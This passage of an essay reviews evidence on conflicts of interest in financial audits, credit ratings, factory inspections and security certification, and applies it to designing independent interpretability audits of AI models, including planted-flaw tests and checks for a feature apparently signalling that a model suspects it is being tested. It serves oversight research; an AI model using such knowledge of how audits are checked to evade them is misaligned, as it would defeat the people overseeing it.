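*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes a first experiment in which 139 auditors from one of the four largest American firms judged five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. No fee or future contract depended on their answers. The auditors also had reason to be strict, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an audit firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

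Two further experiments tested whether people could drop the bias when paid to do so. Members of the public worked in groups of four, in which two people played the buyer and seller of a fictional company and the other two played their agents. The agents first advised their clients on the company's value. Each agent then gave the experimenter a private appraisal, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of professors had settled on.

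The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. When asked how far their role had moved their appraisals, the agents gave answers that accounted for only about $1 million of that $7.8 million gap. Some agents earned a flat fee, some shared in their client's result, and some hoped for further business from the client. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found no significant difference in private bias between these groups, but they had only 56 agents across six conditions and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

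In the third experiment every agent earned a flat fee, and the gap was still about $5 million. Agents who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased than the rest, though the difference could have been due to chance. Agents were also overconfident. Fifty-seven percent bet that their appraisal was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and 25% were right.

These agents had just been arguing for one side, which an auditor is not supposed to do, so the accountants' experiment is the closer comparison, and its effect was smaller. But an auditor who has spent weeks with a developer's engineers, learning why they think an odd activation pattern is harmless, has also heard one side at length. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the gradual version of this process "moral seduction", in which professionals are often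 unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

Better incentives worked in Gujarat, which is compatible with the laboratory result if the auditors were doing different things. A firm that invents readings for one factory and reports real ones for another in the same season is making a choice, and it can choose differently when the rewards change. The agents in the laboratory had no such choice, because they did not know how biased they were. They also had only a few dollars at stake and no feedback, whereas the researchers in Gujarat showed each auditor, before the bonus began, how its first-year readings would have scored. An interpretability auditor could skip the expensive analysis, which better incentives should discourage. It could also do all the work and sincerely read an ambiguous result in the client's favour, which better incentives may not prevent.

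### When auditors disclose the conflict

A cheaper remedy is to leave the conflict of interest in place and tell readers about it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that this could make matters worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. Some of the 147 students in the experiment guessed the value of jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average, after seeing them for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others acted as advisers, who examined the jars closely and wrote down a suggested value for the guessers. Guessers earned more for accuracy. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. The researchers disclosed the second arrangement to some guessers but not to others.

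| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accurate guesses | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but guessers marked it down by only about $2.50 more than they did without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned.

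The harm to the guessers is less certain than the change in the advice, because their drop in earnings just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most people undervalued the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the true value. The average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were more scattered, so their errors were larger. Cain therefore ran a second study with 261 people and four Pittsburgh houses, which people could value more accurately. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000.

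*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one direct replication of this line of work, by Sah in 2019, as successful. Advisers again gave more biased advice when their conflict was disclosed, but Sah found little or no sign that disclosure changed the guesses or made them less accurate. By contrast, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) reported in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure, and that advisers did not find deception more acceptable when the other person knew of the conflict. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy found that letting advisers build reputations restrained self-serving advice only when there was no disclosure.

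Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments in which disclosure helps often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Readers of a real audit don't know whether the auditor's judgement has shifted, or by how much. Even specialists struggle to correct for a disclosed conflict. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study of scientists who review papers for journals, in which most strongly believed they could correct for an author's conflict but usually could not describe an effective way to do so.

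A buyer who reads in a system card that the developer paid the auditor has the same problem. Disclosure is still useful to researchers. If they know who paid for each of 50 audits, they can check whether auditors paid by the developer find fewer flaws, which a reader of one audit cannot do. The experiments don't justify keeping conflicts secret, but they give reason to doubt that disclosing a conflict protects readers as well as removing it would.

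### Checking a reading and checking an interpretation

The Gujarat reform relied on back-checkers being able to repeat auditors' measurements. Both used the same standard procedure, and the amount of particulate matter in a chimney does not depend on who measures it. A single disagreement might reflect a change in the factory's output between visits, but when an auditor's readings are lower than the back-checks at factory after factory, the auditor is almost certainly at fault.

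Parts of an interpretability audit allow a similar check. With the same weights, prompts and code, a second team should get nearly the same activations and probe scores. Comparing the results would expose an auditor who had invented them or never run the analysis, which was the main problem in Gujarat. Repeating the analysis would not settle whether a feature the first team labelled "suspects a test" represents that suspicion. The second team can offer its own label, but there is no agreed way to tell which label is right.

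It is hard to pay AI auditors for accuracy when the only check is a second team's audit. Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden flaw, and that a careful team detects 60% of the flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound models. If their errors are independent, two careful teams will reach the same verdict on 79% of models. An auditor that clears every model without looking will agree with a careful second team on 85%, so a bonus for agreement would pay that auditor more than a careful one. Paying only for flaws that both teams report would remove the reward for clearing everything, but an auditor could then earn every bonus by reporting a flaw in every model. A commissioner can avoid both problems by scoring auditors on models for which it already knows the answer, for instance because it planted the flaws itself.

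The Gujarat experiment largely avoided this difficulty because violations were common and the readings were numbers on a shared scale. It also had far more audits to compare. Only a few developers build the most capable AI models, so collecting enough back-checks to tell a biased auditor from an unlucky one could take years.

Random assignment carries over better to interpretability audits, since it removes the reward for leniency even when nobody can verify the findings. Yearly reassignment would be wasteful if each new auditor had to spend months learning a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where learning about a client is expensive. An incumbent auditor's quasi-rents would matter less under random assignment, because the developer would not decide whether the auditor kept the work.

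The experiments on allegiance suggest that auditors could also favour a government agency or an insurer that hired them. Such a commissioner may prefer a particular result, and an auditor who senses this may lean towards false alarms. Otzipka and Volbert's court-appointed experts fell between the other two groups on average but did not differ significantly from either, which is weak evidence that a neutral commissioner helps. Hiding the commissioner's preference from the people who interpret the results might help more. For example, an analyst can label features without knowing which label would delay a release.

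Gujarat's factories also had little choice about taking part. Refusing an audit could lead to closure, and the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment. An AI developer that takes part voluntarily can turn down an auditor it did not choose. Even in Gujarat, about three in ten factories filed no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that the control-group factories that didn't file included some of the dirtiest.

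## Records of financial audits, credit ratings and factory inspections

Outside an experiment, companies usually choose their own auditors and keep them for years. Researchers have used records of these relationships to study whether auditors, rating agencies and factory inspectors report fewer problems when the party they assess pays them or can replace them. The records cover thousands of engagements with real fees and careers at stake. But companies that switch auditors or buy consulting from them also differ from other companies in size, growth and financial health, so differences in their audit results may reflect those traits rather than the auditor's incentives. Researchers also rarely know whether a particular set of accounts was sound, so they judge audits by indirect signs, such as restatements (a company's later corrections to its published accounts) and warnings that a company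 might not survive.

### Whether new clients pay less

DeAngelo's theory predicts that auditors charge new clients less than established ones. Simon and Francis (1988) tested this on American companies and estimated a discount of about 24% in the first year and about 15% in each of the next two. Gregory and Collier (1996), in *Audit Fees And Auditor Change*, found price cutting and a later recovery in fees in British data for 1991. Of 34 American studies published between 2011 and 2018, 27 reported the discount.

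Barua and colleagues traced much of this evidence to a gap in American disclosure rules. A company that changes auditors partway through the year has to publish only the new auditor's fee, although the old auditor has usually done some of that year's work, such as reviewing quarterly accounts. In 62% of 3,102 auditor changes between 2004 and 2015, the company disclosed only the new auditor's fee. When companies disclosed both fees, new auditors hired in the first quarter received 78% of the year's total on average, and those hired in the fourth quarter received 59%.

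Barua and colleagues ran the standard analysis on 46,970 yearly records and found the usual discount on a new auditor's fees. The discount disappeared in the new auditor's first full year. When they estimated what the new auditor would have charged for the whole of the year in which it arrived, their estimate for the average client was higher than the normal fee.

That correction has not settled the question. *Further Evidence From U.S.-Traded Foreign Companies* (2026) applied it to 5,568 yearly records of foreign companies and still found discounts. In *Pricing of Risky Initial Audit Engagements*, Elliott, Ghosh and Peltier found that the largest audit firms charged significantly more in the first year if the client had reported a dispute with its previous auditor or a problem such as a restatement. A sample with many troubled companies could therefore hide a discount that ordinary companies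 receive.

Few researchers have asked whether discounted audits are worse. Barua and colleagues found no link between discounts and poor work, whether measured by restatements, warnings that a client might not survive, adverse opinions on clients' financial controls, or unusual accounting estimates. They cite a Chinese study by Huang and colleagues (2015), which found that regulators punished auditors more often for discounted audits, but only when the partners who signed the report had also changed. The 2026 study of foreign companies found mixed evidence.

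These results barely weaken DeAngelo's argument, because she thought the danger came from the later profits, not the discount. They suggest that a commissioner shouldn't reject an AI auditor merely for bidding low. The commissioner would learn more by asking what the auditor expects to earn from the developer afterwards.

### Enron, Arthur Andersen and consulting income

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Many people concluded that the fees for other services had led Andersen to tolerate Enron's accounting. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

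Enron's fees are a weaker explanation for Andersen as a whole. The firm took in roughly $9 billion a year worldwide, so Enron's $52 million was about 0.6% of its revenue. If profit was roughly proportional to revenue, the earlier calculation about reputation implies that honesty was more profitable for the firm as long as the chance of exposure was above 0.6%. But the Houston partners who served Enron depended on that one client for much of their income and standing.

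Demetrios Logothetis, who chairs the US audit regulator, blames the way Andersen made decisions. Ho (2026), in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*, quotes him as saying that Andersen gave each signing partner the last word on the accounting. The firm's technical specialists told the Enron partner what the accounting should be, and he ignored them. Logothetis spent 40 years at a rival firm, so he is not a neutral source on Andersen. Still, his account explains how a firm with every reason to protect its reputation could fail to do so, because the people to whom that reputation was worth most did not make the decision.

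Once American companies had to publish what they paid their auditors for each kind of work, researchers could test across many companies whether consulting income usually weakens audits. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied 1,158 financially distressed companies and found no significant link between how much auditors earned from non-audit services and how likely they were to warn that the client might not survive.

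Studies using other measures found different results. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought more non-audit services were more likely to just meet analysts' profit forecasts and had larger accounting adjustments that business conditions did not explain. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) showed that the result for adjustments depended on how researchers measured them. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) found signs of weaker audits in the years before the ban among clients that bought more non-audit services from their auditor the following year.

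All these comparisons share a confound, because a company that is growing fast or buying other businesses needs more consulting and its accounts are also harder to get right. The opposite bias is possible too, because an auditor that has worked on a client's tax affairs may understand its accounts better. The results may also differ because the studies measured different things. Outsiders can compare a warning that a company may not survive with what later happened to it, but few ever learn that an auditor accepted a generous estimate. If consulting income does harm, it should do so mostly in judgements that outsiders can't check. For AI auditors that also sell services to developers, these include judgements about what a feature in a model represents.

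### Companies that shop for opinions

Early studies of opinion shopping compared a company's audit report before and after it changed auditors. Companies often left after a bad report, but their next report was not usually much better, so shopping seemed to fail. This comparison leaves out what the old auditor would have written. A company whose finances were getting worse might receive a bad report from its new auditor and still have avoided a worse one from the old one. A company can also shop by keeping an auditor it knows is lenient.

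In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, Clive Lennox (2000) built a statistical model of the opinions that auditors gave British companies. He used it to predict the report each company would have received if it had made the opposite decision about whether to switch auditors. By his estimates, companies would have received unfavourable reports more often under the opposite decision, which suggests that their actual decisions got them better reports.

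Nobody sees the report that an unchosen auditor would have written, so Lennox's result depends on the model used to predict it. The result also can't distinguish a company that avoided an honest auditor from one that avoided an auditor prone to false alarms. But Lennox's design shows why a list of dismissed auditors would be a poor test of whether AI developers shop for auditors, since a developer that keeps renewing a lenient auditor would never appear on it.

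### What happened when S&P began to charge issuers

In July 1974, the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for its bond ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) treats the four years between the two changes as a natural experiment. It compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Any change in the bond or the bond market should have affected both ratings.

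Before the switch, S&P rated the bonds lower than Moody's did. Afterwards its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate the average increase at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. That saved the issuer about 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Ratings rose only for bonds with high expected fees, where S&P had more to gain from leniency, or low credit quality, where the issuer had more need of it.

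This is stronger evidence than a comparison of companies that happened to pay different fees. But it rests on one agency and one date, and S&P may have changed other things in 1974. It also leaves open whether the higher ratings were less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) gives another interpretation of the same events, in which a contract with the issuer can give an agency information that the public does not have. After the agencies adopted issuer payment, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of investor-paid agencies. Companies that issuer-paid agencies viewed more optimistically also tended to earn more later.

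The pattern across bonds fits both explanations, because private information is also most useful for judging weak companies. The evidence from defaults is stronger, since it compares ratings with what later happened, and it favours the second explanation. But both effects could be present, because an agency can become better at ranking borrowers while overrating those that pay it most.

Investors seem to suspect that issuer-paid ratings are sometimes inflated. Badoer, Demiroglu and James found in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* that investors demand higher yields from a company when its issuer-paid rating is better than its investor-paid one. Investor-paid ratings can be inflated too. Rules often limit how many low-rated bonds an institution may hold, so an investor that wants a risky, high-yielding bond would like it to have a good rating. Fazeli (2020) found in *Conflict of Interests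 in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields.

Interpretability auditors also need private information, and a developer is more likely to give weights and training records to an auditor it has a contract with. If the 2014 study is right, an auditor that avoids ties to the developer to protect its independence might do worse work. However, the developer can sign a contract that grants access and protects its secrets, while a third party pays the auditor's fee.

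### What factory auditors write down

Clothing and electronics brands hire auditing firms to check whether their suppliers obey rules on child labour, wages, working hours and safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses the records of one of the largest such firms, covering 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It compares different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as industry and location, don't affect the comparison. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

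When the factory or its agent paid, auditors recorded 8% fewer violations than when the brand paid. The brand nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews gave no sign that the decision depended on how well a factory was doing. The difference is small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat, although the two studies measured different things. One possible reason is that Gujarat's factories chose their auditors, whereas these auditors worked on a brand's behalf even when the factory paid. If so, preventing the audited party from choosing its auditor may matter more than preventing it from paying the auditor.

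Teams recorded 4% fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before. Familiarity seems to have contributed to this, because Short and colleagues adjusted for factories' improvement over time, with 0.9 fewer violations at the second audit than the first and 2.8 fewer at the fourth.

Better-trained teams, by contrast, recorded more violations. The auditing firm taught courses on skills such as reading national labour laws and spotting doctored payrolls. A team whose most trained member had taken nine courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose most trained member had taken two. A graduate degree made no significant difference. Violations recorded also rose with experience, but by less and less. Teams that included a woman recorded 6% to 7% more violations than all-male teams.

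The firm did not assign its auditors at random. It said it matched them to factories by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor, and further tests by Short and colleagues found no evidence that the assignments had distorted the results. A more serious limitation is that nobody repeated the inspections, so a longer list of violations may mean that the auditors discovered more, were more willing to report what they discovered, or wrote up trivial matters. Any ranking of interpretability auditors by how many flaws they report would have the same ambiguity.

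### Fresh eyes and lost knowledge

The 4% effect of earlier visits supports the case for rotation, which means replacing auditors after a fixed time. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to change every five years but lets the firm stay. The European Union requires listed companies to change the firm, normally after ten years, although member states can allow extensions. A new auditor has fewer friends among the client's staff and no past decisions to defend, but it also knows less about the client.

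Comparisons between long-serving and new auditors are a poor guide to how long service affects the quality of accounts, because healthy companies are more likely than troubled ones to keep their auditors. Compulsory changes give better evidence because they happen on a fixed schedule, whatever the company's condition. In China, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors required more corrections to clients' draft accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. In the United States, by contrast, Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014) found signs of poorer financial reporting in the first two years after a change of partner.

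The Chinese result for a partner's final year suggests that some of the benefit comes before the new partner takes over. A partner who knows that a successor will soon read the files has a reason to clean them up. Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013) point out that an auditor in its last year with a client has less reason to give in to the client's demands, but may also move its best staff to other work.

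Rotation alone may achieve little if the audited party still picks the replacement. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop the false readings.

In an interpretability audit, replacing the lead analyst and keeping the rest of the team would lose less knowledge than replacing the auditing organisation. The best time to replace the organisation may be when the developer moves to a new model, because the incumbent then loses much of its advantage. A departing auditor could also be required to leave its code, labels and failed analyses to its successor, which would preserve some knowledge and give auditors a reason to keep honest notes.

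### How the US regulator inspects auditors

After the failures of Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The board inspects audit firms with 100 or more listed clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years.

The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes how inspectors reviewed parts of 64 audits. They chose 48 because of their risks and 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four to study emerging topics. The inspectors generally concentrated on the difficult parts of each audit, such as revenue. They worked from the auditor's files and the client's public disclosures, and had no direct access to the client's managers or books.

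An audit counts as deficient (a "Part I.A" finding) if the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, even if the accounts are correct. In one of Deloitte's three deficient audits, the firm had not tested any controls over the prices the client used to record revenue in certain business units. The PCAOB publishes such findings without naming the client. It must keep its criticisms of the firm's overall quality control secret unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. The PCAOB's *Looking to the Future* describes this secrecy as an incentive to fix the problems.

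An inspector of interpretability audits could do the same. The inspector could check whether the auditor compared its steering result with the effects of steering along unrelated directions, tested its probe on new kinds of data, and kept results that contradicted its conclusion. None of this would require settling what a feature represents. These checks would not prove the conclusion right, but they would show when it had too little evidence to support it.

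Inspections seem to improve audits. Some countries refused to let the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspect their auditors who had clients listed in the United States. Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with ones the PCAOB could inspect. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might not survive, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. Countries that refuse access may differ from others in ways that change over time, so inspections may not explain the whole difference.

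DeFond and Lennox (2017) studied audits of clients' financial controls. After inspectors found more faults in these audits, auditors issued more adverse opinions to clients whose accounts contained errors. This is better evidence of improvement than a general rise in adverse opinions, which might only have meant more false alarms. Audit fees also rose, so clients paid for some of the improvement.

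### The leaked inspection lists at KPMG

Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The information came from a former inspector whom the firm had hired and from a person still working at the regulator. Senior staff had colleagues review those audits and revise the files after the firm had already issued its reports, so that inspectors would find fewer faults. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB. The settlement also covered cheating by staff on internal training exams.

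Audit firms can prepare for inspections without leaked information. Ho quotes Logothetis as saying that large firms take a list of risky clients that inspectors might choose and "send an army of people out there to review their workpapers." This is legal and may improve those audits, but it also means that the inspected audits may be better than the rest. Inspecting audits at random partly tests whether firms neglect the ones they don't expect to be checked. Inspectors had chosen all three of Deloitte's deficient audits in 2025 for their risks, and found none among the 12 they chose at random. This gives no hint of such neglect at Deloitte, but 12 audits are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

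Predictable checks would be a bigger problem in AI, where an auditor may complete only a few large audits a year and can assume that someone will check each one. The checker can keep some unpredictability by not revealing in advance which part of the audit it will repeat. If the auditor has to deposit its code and results before learning which part will be repeated, it can't improve the record afterwards.

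### The 2025 results and the regulator's own position

The PCAOB published its latest reports on the six largest firms on 13 August 2026. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives, for each of the past three years, the share of inspected audits that were deficient.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
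| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the first four firms, known as the Big Four, fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, counts one restatement connected with the 312 audits that inspectors examined at the six firms. Audits of brokerage firms look worse. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports problems in 66% of those that the PCAOB inspected in 2025.

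Inspectors mostly pick risky audits, so these figures don't estimate the quality of all audits. The PCAOB also warns that the mix of audits changes, so results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms. Ernst & Young attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical of these results. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the Big Four rate would have been 14% or 17% in 2025 if the previous trend had continued, and that the drop to 8% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The PCAOB published a staff study in 2025 of the previous year's improvement, but no such study accompanied the larger improvement that followed. The four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous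 year's all had the same date. Kramer suspects that firms may have persuaded the board, or less probably the SEC, to remove findings that inspectors had proposed.

He concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process. His calculation rules out luck in the choice of audits, but not a real improvement or a change in how inspectors chose them. Firms can formally contest findings. They have 30 days to object to a draft, and can then ask the SEC for a review. The PCAOB (2026) updated one inspection report after the SEC ruled on such a request.

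The regulator's position has weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. According to CFO Dive, the SEC also approved a 2026 budget of $362 million for the board, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52%. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the board approved a further cut in November, which still needs the SEC's consent.

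Logothetis wants inspectors to focus more on firms' quality control and on the risks most likely to cause a major failure. He told investors that aviation regulators certify safety by examining each airline's records and processes, not by checking a few dozen aircraft. His account of Andersen supports the focus on quality control. This approach would require close scrutiny of the firms' quality control systems, but Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to drop a requirement that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate those systems.

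Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so no single audit firm can cut off its income. The SEC can, because it approves the PCAOB's budget and appoints its board. A body that checked AI auditors would need some protection from its own overseers as well as from the companies it inspected. Publishing inspection reports gives a little of that protection. Kramer could question the 2025 results because the law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on every inspection of a listed company's auditor, even when the findings are not embarrassing.

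## Penetration testing and security certification: what buyers get

Inspectors of financial audits mostly have to work from the auditor's files. Researchers can check computer security assessments more directly by building a system with known flaws, buying an assessment of it, and counting the flaws the assessor misses. As in AI auditing, the assessed company normally picks and pays the assessor, and its customers often see only a certificate.

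### How a penetration test works

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system. For *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem* (2016), Knowles, Baron and McGarr interviewed 54 people about such tests, nearly all of them in the UK: 32 who sold tests, 15 who bought them, and nine from bodies that set standards for them (two people were counted in two groups). A typical test begins with negotiations over its scope, meaning the systems the testers may attack, the methods they may use and the time they have. The client then signs a document authorising the attack.

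The testers gather information about the systems and look for weaknesses. They may then exploit a weakness to see how much access it gives them. For example, they might use an outdated program to take control of a web server, and from there reach a customer database. Finally, they write a report that lists the flaws, rates their severity and recommends fixes.

Some buyers get much less than this. Several testing firms told Knowles and colleagues that by default they checked that the weaknesses they found were real but did not exploit them further. Clients worried about damage to live services, and short engagements left little time to test an attack safely first. Other firms reportedly sold automated scans as penetration tests. One client complained that "you need to be an expert yourself to buy an expert".

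### A truthful pass on a narrow scope

A buyer may learn very little even from a competent test and an accurate report. Suppose a company has 100 servers, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw, and has ten of them tested. Even testers who never miss a flaw will find nothing 60% of the time. After a clean report, there is still a 99% chance that at least one of the other 90 servers has a serious flaw. The company can improve its odds of a clean report by choosing the ten servers it maintains best.

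Buyers have most reason to narrow the scope of a test when a finding brings a penalty. British public bodies that want to join the government's shared network must pass a test under the CHECK scheme. Several public-sector clients told Knowles and colleagues that their peers deliberately narrowed the scope of these tests, because the scheme was punitive and bad results made them look worse than similar organisations. Two testing firms had heard the same. This evidence is second-hand, and one client said it wanted a broad scope. A single broad test costs less than separate tests for the network and for everything else, so clients that narrowed the scope may have given up a saving.

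An AI developer would have a similar incentive to narrow the audit if any serious finding automatically delayed a release, such as by limiting it to one version of the model or to a question the developer already expected to pass. Softer penalties would weaken this incentive but also make findings matter less. A commissioner can keep the penalties if someone other than the developer approves the scope and the published report lists what the developer excluded.

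### Uneven reports and what accreditation covers

Testers were generally happy with their own reports but scathing about everyone else's, which they called "appalling" and "shocking". Smaller clients tended to be satisfied with the quality of reports, while larger clients, which usually had more technical staff, saw more variation. The clients least able to judge a report may therefore have been the easiest to please, although small clients may also have needed simpler reports.

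The firms followed no common method and rated severity on different scales, so clients had trouble comparing results between firms or tracking their own progress. Only nine of the 32 testers said they gave clients a proof of concept, such as a script that reproduces the flaw. Most firms instead offered to retest, usually for a fee. One tester called leaving out the proof of concept a business decision. A contract for an interpretability audit can avoid this problem by requiring the auditor to hand over the code, prompts and settings behind each finding.

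Accreditation helps buyers exclude incompetent firms. CREST, a British industry body, examines individual testers and reviews firms' methods, security and staff training. Member firms must also accept its complaints process. The government's National Cyber Security Centre runs another scheme, CHECK, and CREST's *A Guide to Penetration Testing* (2024) notes that firms need CHECK clearance to supply government departments. Most of the people Knowles and colleagues interviewed thought these schemes had made British firms more professional.

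Accreditation mainly shows that a firm is capable of good work, but a client needs to know whether its own test was done well. At the time of the interviews, the government reviewed the quality of CHECK reports and also asked each firm for two examples a year that best showed its technical ability. Because the firms picked these examples themselves, they were weak evidence of the firms' ordinary work. CREST did not audit its members' reports, and two of the testers thought it should.

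One weakness of exams is that candidates can learn the questions beforehand. In August 2020, someone posted files online that appeared to contain notes on the tasks in CREST's exams, which raised concerns that some candidates may have known them in advance. An exam for AI auditors would therefore need new problems each time.

### Scanning a shop with planted flaws

Businesses that accept payment cards must follow a security standard set by a council of the card companies. Most online shops show that they comply by filling in a questionnaire about themselves and passing a remote scan every three months. The shop buys the scan from a commercial vendor and sends the result to its bank. Only large merchants also need an on-site inspection.

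Rahaman, Wang and Yao (*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, 2020) tested the vendors with an online shop that had 35 deliberate flaws. A remote scanner could in principle detect 29 of them, and the standard required merchants to fix 26 of those. The researchers posed as an ordinary merchant and ordered scans from six vendors. After each scan, they fixed only what the vendor insisted on and ordered another, until the shop passed. This measured both what a scanner could detect and what its vendor would certify.

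| Vendor | Price | Approved by the card council | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws fixed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 10 |
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 10 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 13 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 9 |

All six vendors certified the shop while it still had major flaws. Even the strictest certified it with seven of the 29 flaws still in place. Price was a poor guide to quality, since vendors 1 and 4 used the same scanning system but one charged six times as much as the other.

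In some cases, the scanners failed to find the flaw at all. None detected that customers' login details could travel unencrypted. They also missed both places where an attacker could type database commands into a login form and have the shop carry them out, a common attack called SQL injection. The shop's records show that each scanner sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, so they had evidently tested for flaws of this kind. Rahaman and colleagues concede that such flaws are hard to find from outside.

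Vendors also mishandled problems they had found. All six scanners detected that the shop's database accepted connections from anywhere on the internet, which should have been an automatic failure under the council's guidelines. Four vendors rated it minor and issued the certificate anyway. A bank that looked only at the certificate would not have learned of the problem. Better tools would not have helped, because the vendors had already found the problem.

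The study also found that Vendor 2's scanner wrongly flagged the shop's currency menu as vulnerable to SQL injection, and the researchers had to change sound code to get their certificate. A merchant in that position might well move to a more lenient vendor. Rahaman and colleagues point out that strict vendors may also lose merchants frustrated at failing.

Six vendors and one shop are a small sample, so Rahaman and colleagues also examined 1,203 real websites that took card payments. They checked for only 17 of the flaws, using a tool that would not disrupt the sites. They found that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that the standard required merchants to fix. The researchers could not confirm that each site had passed a scan, but assumed that most had because banks require it. Some banks may not have received the reports or read them carefully.

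The card council already used planted flaws to approve vendors. The four approved vendors had passed its test but then missed serious flaws in a shop they had not seen before, possibly because they had learned what the test contained. The council told the researchers that preventing vendors from learning the test was a priority and that it kept changing the test. It also said the test left out flaws with a severity below 4 out of 10, but that can't explain the missed SQL injection, which scores 9.8.

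The council also warned or removed vendors after complaints from their customers. This is unlikely to catch lenient vendors, because a merchant that passed easily has little reason to complain. Secret tests by someone posing as a customer are a better check, since the vendor cannot make a special effort for them. They would be harder to arrange for interpretability audits, because there are few developers and an auditor would probably notice a request from an unfamiliar one. Instead, a cooperating developer could include a model with a planted flaw among the real ones it submits for audit.

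Rahaman and colleagues withheld the vendors' names, so buyers could not use the results to choose a better scanner. Some vendors' terms of service barred customers from publishing benchmark results. Anyone who commissions AI audits should refuse such a clause and reserve the right to publish how well each auditor detected planted flaws.

### Certificates that attract the wrong applicants

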